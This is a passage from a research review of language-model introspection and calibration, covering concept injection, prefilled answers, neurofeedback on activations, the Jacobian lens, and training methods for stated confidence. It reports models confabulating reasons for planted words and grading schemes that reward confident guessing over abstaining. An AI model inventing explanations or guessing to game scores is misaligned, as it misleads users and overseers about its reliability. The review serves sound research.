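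Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for the reported detections. The vectors might just make the model say yes, so he injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It didn't say yes any more often. The model might also claim a detection because this lets it talk about the injected concept, so he changed the prompt to have the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

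Detection depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Its reply suggested any awareness of the injected concept in only two of 50 trials. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and dependent on context, and says that models usually fail. He also warns that they may invent the details they add about what an injected thought is like.

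In another test, he injected the representation of an unrelated word while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models performed both tasks well above chance. They weighted the injected representation by relevance, because the task determined whether it affected the answer.

### Accepting a planted answer

Users can write the beginning of a model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically said it was an accident.

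He then repeated the test with the bread vector injected before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason. Injecting the vector later, during the question about its intention, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on activity from before the reply, much as Gemma's judgments of its own answers depend on activity at earlier tokens. The injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, so the mechanism probably differs from the one that detects injected thoughts.

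Here the model used an internal state to judge an output, but it could not detect that the state was false. In the bridge example, if someone prefilled the answer 1923 and the garbled page had already caused the activity before the answer to represent 1923, the model might describe the wrong date as its own answer.

### Privileged access

A model can also describe its internal state correctly from clues that anyone could see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) gives an example from earlier research on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model could correctly identify its temperature after writing a sentence. But whatever the setting, it generally reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence. Another model could infer the temperature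 from the same text.

The model therefore showed no privileged access, meaning no information about its own states that an outside observer with the same text would lack. Concept injection tests for such access because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. Other experiments don't always rule out clues in the text.

### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method in *Language models are capable of metacognitive monitoring and control of their internal activations*. They used short descriptions of actions, some morally acceptable and some not, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". For each sentence, they measured how far the model's activation $h$ lay along a chosen direction $w$:

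$$z = w \cdot h$$

They divided the sentences into two groups by their values of $z$ and labelled the groups 0 and 1. They then put labelled sentences into a new prompt, without explaining the labels, and asked the model to label another sentence. Because a correct label matches a measurement of the model's own activity, they took success as evidence that the model can monitor that activity.

To test control, the researchers asked the model to imitate one of the labels. In one version, the model wrote its own sentence, and in the other, the researchers replaced its reply with a fixed sentence. In both versions, $z$ tended to move in the requested direction.

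Some directions came from a probe that separated acceptable from unacceptable actions. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Liu and colleagues found that how well models could report or control a direction depended on the number of examples, whether the direction had a clear meaning, and how much of the variation it explained. The directions that models could report or control spanned far fewer dimensions than the whole activation space.

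This limit may simply reflect how easily the model can infer the rule behind a direction's labels from the text. If a direction separates kind acts from cruel ones, the model can already apply that rule. But the labels look almost random when a direction has no clear meaning and explains little of the variation, and a few hundred examples may not reveal any rule. This explanation doesn't require the model to have any access to its activations beyond what it needs to process text.

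### What the text already reveals

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, and that the model's report must come from second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about one of its own representations. Activity that encodes "my answer was a guess" would count as second-order, whereas activity that encodes "cruel" would not.

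Researchers first tested whether the neurofeedback task requires privileged access. They randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so they could still measure the resulting direction, but it no longer corresponded to right and wrong. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B dropped almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

For the first principal component, classifiers trained on the token vectors that enter the first layer predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The labels are therefore largely predictable from the words alone, and success on the task doesn't require privileged access.

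Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the re-analysis doesn't show that models lack such access. An arbitrary direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is hard to learn from at most 500 examples, even for a system that can read its own activations. The researchers repeated the shuffled-label test with enough examples on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, and its accuracy was again low.

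The evidence for control has the same problem. A model that recognises the pattern in the labels can write a kind sentence, and its activations will shift accordingly. Replacing the sentence doesn't fully solve this because, as Aoki and colleagues point out, the model may have already planned a kind sentence, and its activations may still reflect that plan.

### Reporting the balance between two answers

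Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied neurofeedback to knowledge conflicts. They needed a measure of how strongly each competing answer was present in a model's activations while it reasoned. They copied each activation into a separate run of the model, in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model then mentioned the answer. An answer's belief dominance is the share of activations for which it did:

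$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here $h_i^\ell$ is the activation at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and $\psi$ is 1 if the model mentions answer $b$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 activations produce "Paris" 90 times and "New York" 20 times. Paris then scores 0.45 and New York 0.10, so the balance is 0.35 in favour of Paris.

The table shows the median balance for factual questions. Positive numbers indicate a balance towards the model's stored answer, and negative numbers indicate a balance towards the false answer in the prompt.

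| Prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False claim, no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False claim from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust stored knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

False claims had more effect when they came from an encyclopedia than from Reddit. This is modest evidence that models weight a source by its reliability, and the circuit studies of knowledge conflicts did not make this comparison. But claims from an encyclopedia had hardly more effect than claims with no source. Because every claim was false, the experiment also can't show whether the models gave each source the right amount of weight.

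The balance also affected the answers. When the researchers amplified the representation of the answer a model hadn't chosen, the logits moved towards that answer in 67 to 85% of the factual questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether the models could report their belief dominance, dividing the scores into low, middle and high. They gave each model 30 labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. On factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39 to 43% of the time and Llama did barely better than chance.

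The researchers then injected an activation that represented the false answer, without changing the text. On factual questions, Gemma rated the false answer's dominance "high" in 47% of trials, up from 17%, and "low" in 20%, down from 54%. It rated the stored answer's dominance "high" in 23% of trials, down from 35%. Llama's ratings also shifted on factual questions, but not on pronouns.

Singh and colleagues re-examined the labelling task with a classifier that saw only the initial vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and not the question or the false claim. It did as well as the models or better. For the false answer, it reached 55% accuracy against Llama's 54%, and 50% against Gemma's 42%. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on simple properties such as how often a name appears in text. But the comparison was uneven, because the classifier learned from 450 examples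 and the models from 30. The result shows that the names contain the necessary information, but not that the models could learn to use it from so few examples.

The injection experiment is the best reply to this objection. Gemma's reports changed when only its activations did, so they don't depend only on the text. Singh and colleagues respond that a model could compute its rating from its representations of the names, so altering one of those representations would alter the rating even if the model represented nothing about its own beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that the report depends on an internal state, but not that the model represents that state as its own.

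Whether a model has privileged access to its own states may not matter much for weighing evidence. Suppose a model's stored answers about rarely mentioned places are usually wrong. If the model relied more on the prompt whenever a place's name was rare, it would weigh its sources well without such access.

### Telling an injection from an unusual prompt

Singh and colleagues also questioned what models detect in concept injection. An injected vector makes the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something is wrong, without detecting an intervention on its activations. They used open-weight models because the Claude models' activations are not available outside Anthropic.

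The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every response. They did not alter the activations in these trials, so the model should have reported no injection. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection, 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt, and none of the ordinary trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both detected real injections with few false alarms, but they also mistook manipulated prompts for injections.

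Next, they let the models choose among an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B responded under one wording of the instructions.

| What the researchers did | Reported neither | Reported an injection | Reported a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

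Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama mistook real injections for manipulated prompts almost as often as it correctly identified them. Its reports were still somewhat informative, since it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt. But with the wording used in their main experiment, it performed near chance.

The failure may be partly due to difficulty with the classification task rather than with introspection. The manipulated prompts stated the obsession in plain text, but in 55% of those trials Llama reported that nothing had happened. The injections also differed from Lindsey's. In the main experiment, the best layer for Llama was layer 2 of 80, and an injection that early may have much the same effect as changing the prompt.

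Other evidence suggests that models are partly detecting anomalies in general rather than specific concepts. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials with random vectors, though the random vectors had to be much stronger than the concept vectors. Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the concept, and that they often guess a common word instead.

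Classifying every trial correctly would not be enough to convince Singh and colleagues that a model monitors its own thoughts. Suppose injections lengthen the activation vector, and a circuit raises the probability of "my activations were altered" whenever the length passes a threshold. The model would report injections accurately, but the circuit would no more monitor the model's thoughts than the metal strip in a thermostat monitors the room.

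They suggest testing such a model on long vectors without an injection, and on injections that don't lengthen the vector. They would also look for other uses of the signal, such as hedging an answer or adjusting confidence, which matter most for weighing evidence. Lindsey scored only Claude's report in the detection trials, so they don't show whether Claude gives less weight to a thought it has detected.

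### Controlling a hidden target

To test control directly, Lindsey also asked models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was closer when he told them to think about the word than when he told them not to, but both were above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. All the models he tested could adjust their activations in this way, though the prompt always named the target word.

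Aoki and colleagues tested whether a model can still control its internal states when it isn't told the target. They told the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score from 0 to 100, which it received after each turn. A probe on the model's activations estimated the probability $p$ that the sentence was positive, and the score was $100p$, rounded down. In other sessions, they subtracted this score from 100, so that negative activity scored higher, or gave random scores.

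The visible text never changed, so an observer could not tell from the conversation what the score measured. Only a model that could relate the score to its own activity could reliably raise it.

The experiments covered two Llama and two Qwen models, with targets for sentiment, morality and truth at five depths in each network. The models were also asked to classify the sentence themselves. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the activity or the classification shifted significantly in the rewarded direction. This happened in 24 of 40 comparisons for sentiment but only 8 of 40 for truth. All the effects were small, and those on activity were less than half a standard deviation. For sentiment at the middle layer, activity became more positive in every condition, even with random scores.

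Chance alone is unlikely to explain 45 significant results after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, but there may be a simpler explanation than control. A series of high scores could make the activity more positive. This effect would reinforce itself if positive activity earns high scores and weaken if it earns low scores. The conditions would then differ even if the model never discovered the target. This explanation would also fit the stronger results for sentiment.

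Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control, but accept that failing this task doesn't rule out the ability. The result matters for weighing because a model may need to rely less on a faulty internal signal that the prompt doesn't name. Lindsey's experiment shows that instructions can change how strongly a model represents a named concept, but there is much less evidence that models can use feedback to find and adjust an unnamed signal.

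### Inferring self-knowledge from choices

Animals can't describe their mental states, so researchers study their self-knowledge through the choices they make. Ackerman adapted this approach to language models in tests such as the Delegate Game, in which a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate.

Suppose the teammate is right 70% of the time, and the model is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 30% of the other half. The team's accuracy is 60% if the model answers everything, 70% if it delegates everything, and 80% if it answers only the half it is good at and delegates the rest. A model can beat both fixed policies only if its choices reflect which questions it is likely to get right.

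Liu and colleagues report that models in Ackerman's games could use their confidence about factual and reasoning questions, and could sometimes anticipate their own answers. They suggest the ability may be specific to certain tasks. In other research they describe, models predicted their success on tasks better than chance, but didn't improve as they became more familiar with the tasks.

The Delegate Game tests something closer to reliability weighting than concept injection, because the model has to compare its own reliability with someone else's. But as with stated confidence, an outsider who could recognise difficult questions might do just as well. Researchers would need to compare the model's choices with the best predictions of its errors from the questions alone to isolate self-knowledge.

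Researchers can also infer the weights a model uses from its choices and compare them with the weights it reports. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as flats or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. They gave each person random weights for five features, and the training examples showed choices that followed those weights without stating them. According to Singh and colleagues, the models then reported the weights in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer them from their recent choices.

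The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Models without the training could not guess the weights, so common sense about what people value doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that a model can partly report how it weighs information. But each person's weights were fixed, so the experiment didn't test whether models can report weights that change with context. The models may also have stored facts about each person's preferences during training and recalled them when asked.

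Liu and colleagues mention a study in which Cash and Oppenheimer tested how well models explain the weight they give different factors in a decision. GPT-5 did about as well as people, but earlier models such as GPT-4o did not.

### Representations that a model can put into words

A model may be able to report only part of the information that affects its answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reportable part, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

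Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

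Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the usual normalisation and unembedding gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to say a word from the use of a representation in a particular sentence. Each word has its own vector, and the J-space consists of the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

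They split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part contained only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped either the inside or the outside part of that item's vector for the same part of another item's. Swapping the inside parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside parts. When they also kept the item from re-entering the J-space, swapping the outside parts had no effect.

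This helps explain why some false reports in concept injection may not be arbitrary. When the researchers started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, the most likely continuation was "elephant". They had not injected that word, but the lens ranked it highly while the model processed the prompt. Injecting the vector for another word at that stage made the model report the new word in most trials.

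The lens also shows this control in more detail. When the model copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top word at several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared and then "seven". Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often, but it still appeared sometimes. Just mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so some of this apparent control could be a simple response to the word.

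The lens selects representations by their effect on words, so a connection between the J-space and speech is partly built into the method. The results for silent reasoning are less expected. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 problems of this kind, swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

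Other tasks did not depend on the J-space in this way. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while it processed the question that followed. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

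Line lengths gave a similar result. In one passage, the model could break its lines at about the right place without any number appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Shifting those numbers from the forties to the sixties changed its answer to 65, but the same intervention did not change where it broke the lines.

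A model could handle reliability in the same way. Signs of a garbled scan might reduce the page's influence on the date through a process that the model can't report. A question about the page's quality might then bring that information into the J-space. If the process that chooses the date doesn't use the J-space, the model could correctly describe the page as unreliable but still give it too much weight. It could also give the page the right weight without being able to say why.

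## What training does to self-assessment

Whether a model uses or reports information about its own accuracy depends largely on what its training favoured. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which favours accurate probabilities. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, much of which doesn't favour them. They may show the model example answers, use people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely.

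### Why predicting text favours calibration

The loss in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose the words "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in" continue with 1932 on 70% of pages and 1923 on the rest. A model that gives 1932 a probability of 70% and 1923 the remaining 30% has an expected loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61. If it gives 1932 a probability of 90%, the expected loss is 0.76, and at 50% it is 0.69.

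A model minimises this loss by matching its probabilities to frequencies in the training text. If most pages gave the wrong date for an event, the best prediction would favour that date. A calibrated text predictor is therefore calibrated about facts only to the extent that its training text is right.

Whole answers raise another difficulty because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by sampling 50 answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning, as described in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers give 1932 in one form or another, the semantic confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

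Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its semantic confidence would lower its loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by making every phrasing of its most likely answer slightly less likely on those questions. To do this, it needs some indication, before it writes the first word, of how likely it is to end up with that answer. The researchers conjecture that pretraining finds the adjustment when this indication is easy to learn, but they have only partial proofs.

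The theory predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons step by step and can't predict its conclusion in advance. Results from more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, mostly fit the theory. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even the smallest, while many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences.

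Base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident instead. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

To test the mechanism, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, which final answers the model would give and how often. Calibration was better where this prediction was easier. So a base model can implicitly estimate how often it will give a particular answer. When the model is calibrated, this is close to an estimate of its own reliability. But the researchers computed the confidence score themselves, and the model didn't report it or act on it.

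### Calibration after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made it widely known that post-training can worsen a model's calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues had found that a single temperature setting could largely correct similar miscalibration in an earlier model.

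The best evidence on newer models comes from open-weight ones, because outsiders can compare their stages of training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports on Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On competition mathematics, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which left less variation that could separate right answers from wrong ones.

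*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks several open models through successive stages of post-training. In the Tülu 3 models, the share of confident errors rose during post-training from 1.16% to 2.79%, which is nearly ten times the base model's share.

Rewarding correct answers alone is also unlikely to undo the damage. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, and hesitant responses can be rare. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models almost every sampled response gave its final decision a probability close to 1, whether or not the decision was right.

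These probabilities are high partly because a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the final token agrees with the preceding text. A probability near 1 is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has other information about its accuracy.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, in terms of incentives. One part of the argument covers pretraining and the other covers post-training.

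The part about pretraining extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should state a false birthday at least about 20% of the time. Even a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each date a probability of 1/365, but any date it picks is almost certainly wrong. It could avoid the error by saying "I don't know", if its training made that response likely.

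Post-training often makes a model unlikely to say "I don't know". Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model is 10% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.1 points and abstaining scores 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

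A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. The break-even point is 75%, where 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. In general, to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty must be:

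$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing tests adopt such penalties and state the threshold in the prompt. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.) *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that post-training damages calibration because developers optimise what they measure and rarely measure calibration.

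The incentive argument shows what would maximise a model's score, but not how much of the model's behaviour comes from that incentive. It is also better at explaining why models fail to abstain than why their confidence ratings are inflated. A grader that scores only the answer gives the same mark whether the stated confidence is 60% or 95%, so it creates no incentive to raise or lower that figure.

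### Training models to abstain

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt does not seem to be enough to make models cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models of the time largely ignored such penalties. The paper instead builds the penalty into the training reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Training with different values of λ produced models with different levels of caution on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions.

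Each of these models learned one level of caution. A single model trained to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated did worse than these specialists. This matters because a model with a usable estimate of its own reliability should be able to apply any threshold to that estimate. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) both aim to train a model that can do this. According to the 2026 paper, the model in an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed to learn distinct behaviour for different thresholds.

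### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach rewards the model for stating accurate confidence along with its answer. In any such experiment, it matters whether the model got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones or only changed its average confidence, whether the gain carried over to new tasks, and whether the model learned to weigh evidence better or only to report its confidence better.

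Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced the most influential version, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, considers its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 at a stated confidence of 60%, 0.27 at 90% and 0.20 at 100%. In general, when the stated confidence equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer.

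Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, which is less than $p^2$. The logarithmic score from pretraining would not work as the second term because its penalties are too large. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by the absurd answer.

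Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs to read. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model needed to be less confident when evidence was missing. The table compares this training with the usual kind, which rewards only correct answers. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets.

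| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
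| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions. Its calibration error of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what it would get by stating 100% confidence every time. RLCR brought average confidence closer to accuracy and also made the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, though, the token probabilities of the correctness-only model separated them slightly better than RLCR's ratings did, so much of the information RLCR added to the ratings was already in the token probabilities of a model without that training.

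Discrimination improved almost as much on the other tasks, where the ratings did better than token probabilities. But the ratings were much worse calibrated there than on HotpotQA, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several incompatible answers to the same question.

Prompting can't account for most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the RLCR model from doing so, its error was still only 0.09.

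There is little sign that the model weighed evidence better, since its accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same as with the ordinary reward. Its confidence ratings did improve accuracy when the researchers used them to weight votes among several sampled answers, but this weighing happened outside the model.

### Ratings that barely move

RLCR worked less well when Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model was 39.1% less accurate on one set of mathematics problems than on another, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

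They trace this to the model's ratings before training, fewer than 5% of which were below 50%. Reinforcement learning adjusts each rating in proportion to how often the model produces it, so it hardly affects ratings the model almost never gives. If a model gives its most common rating 99% of the time, the total gradient on its ratings is at most 0.02. The model can still improve its average calibration by moving between a few high ratings. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, which may partly explain their better result.

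The remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on example confidence ratings before the reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target rating halfway between the share of answers that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They balanced the examples so that every level of confidence appeared equally often. The model learned ratings from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 tests and five reinforcement learning methods, CalibSFT improved calibration and discrimination, while accuracy stayed similar.

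*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar failure in Qwen3-14B. Over 437 steps of training with an RLCR-style reward on trivia questions, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Training the model on confidence estimates derived from its own activations reduced calibration error to 0.031. The reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned, so they are weak evidence against RLCR-style rewards.

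Much of a large drop in calibration error can come from a model learning how often it fails overall. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters played text-based games and rated its chances of success as it went. Only 5.7% of its steps counted as successes. Training with four different calibration rewards lowered its average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that it usually fails. The model also got better at distinguishing successes from failures early in the game, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only the right format. But its ratings were no better than before at identifying the half of the tasks most likely to succeed.

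### Rewarding the ranking of answers

Someone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check mainly needs it to rank the answers well. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) designed a reward for this purpose in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CARE, pools a model's recent answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen level, such as 5%. It rewards right answers above the threshold and penalizes those below it, and does the reverse for wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.5, a right answer earns 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 at 0.3. Further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence ratings.

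After training on mathematics with CARE, a model could answer 42.4% of the questions on mathematics tests while getting at most 5% of those answers wrong. With RLCR, the share was 0.8%, although accuracy was 73.1% with both methods. After training on HotpotQA, the share on other kinds of questions was 23.6% with CARE and 12.3% with RLCR.

The contrast on mathematics overstates the difference. If more than 5% of the answers with the highest rating are wrong, the measure is usually close to zero, however informative the lower ratings are. The error rate averaged over all possible thresholds fell from 19.3% to 12.5% on mathematics, a clear improvement. When the mathematics-trained models answered other kinds of questions, it fell only from 38.7% to 37.7%, and accuracy was 3 percentage points lower with CARE. The 5% thresholds also came from the marked test answers, whereas a user would have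 to choose a threshold in advance.

### Distilling repeated answers into one rating

A model can also learn to rate its confidence from examples, without reinforcement learning. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum even though its activations contained much better information. He registered the method and success criteria before collecting results.

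Cacioli had Gemma answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then set a target confidence for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained Gemma on its most common answer and the target confidence. To avoid teaching it false answers, he kept only questions where the most common answer was right.

The experiment failed. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with a low target, so Gemma was trained on few examples of low confidence and learned to output 95% regardless of the question.

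Cacioli then removed the filter, a change he had not registered in advance, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model that learned the same answers with randomly shuffled ratings reached only 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching the ratings to the right questions. Gemma now rated its confidence in nearly every answer at either 95% or 5%. The answers it rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those it rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Replacing these ratings with 77% and 22% would correct most of their calibration error.

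Cacioli based each target on how many of the ten answers were right, which requires an answer key. He describes the method as compressing self-consistency (how far repeated answers agree) into one rating, but a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent and still have a target of 5%. The use of an answer key also explains why the count itself had an AUROC of 0.999. The method is closer to the P(IK) training by Kadavath and colleagues, in which a model learned from graded answers which questions it tends to get right.

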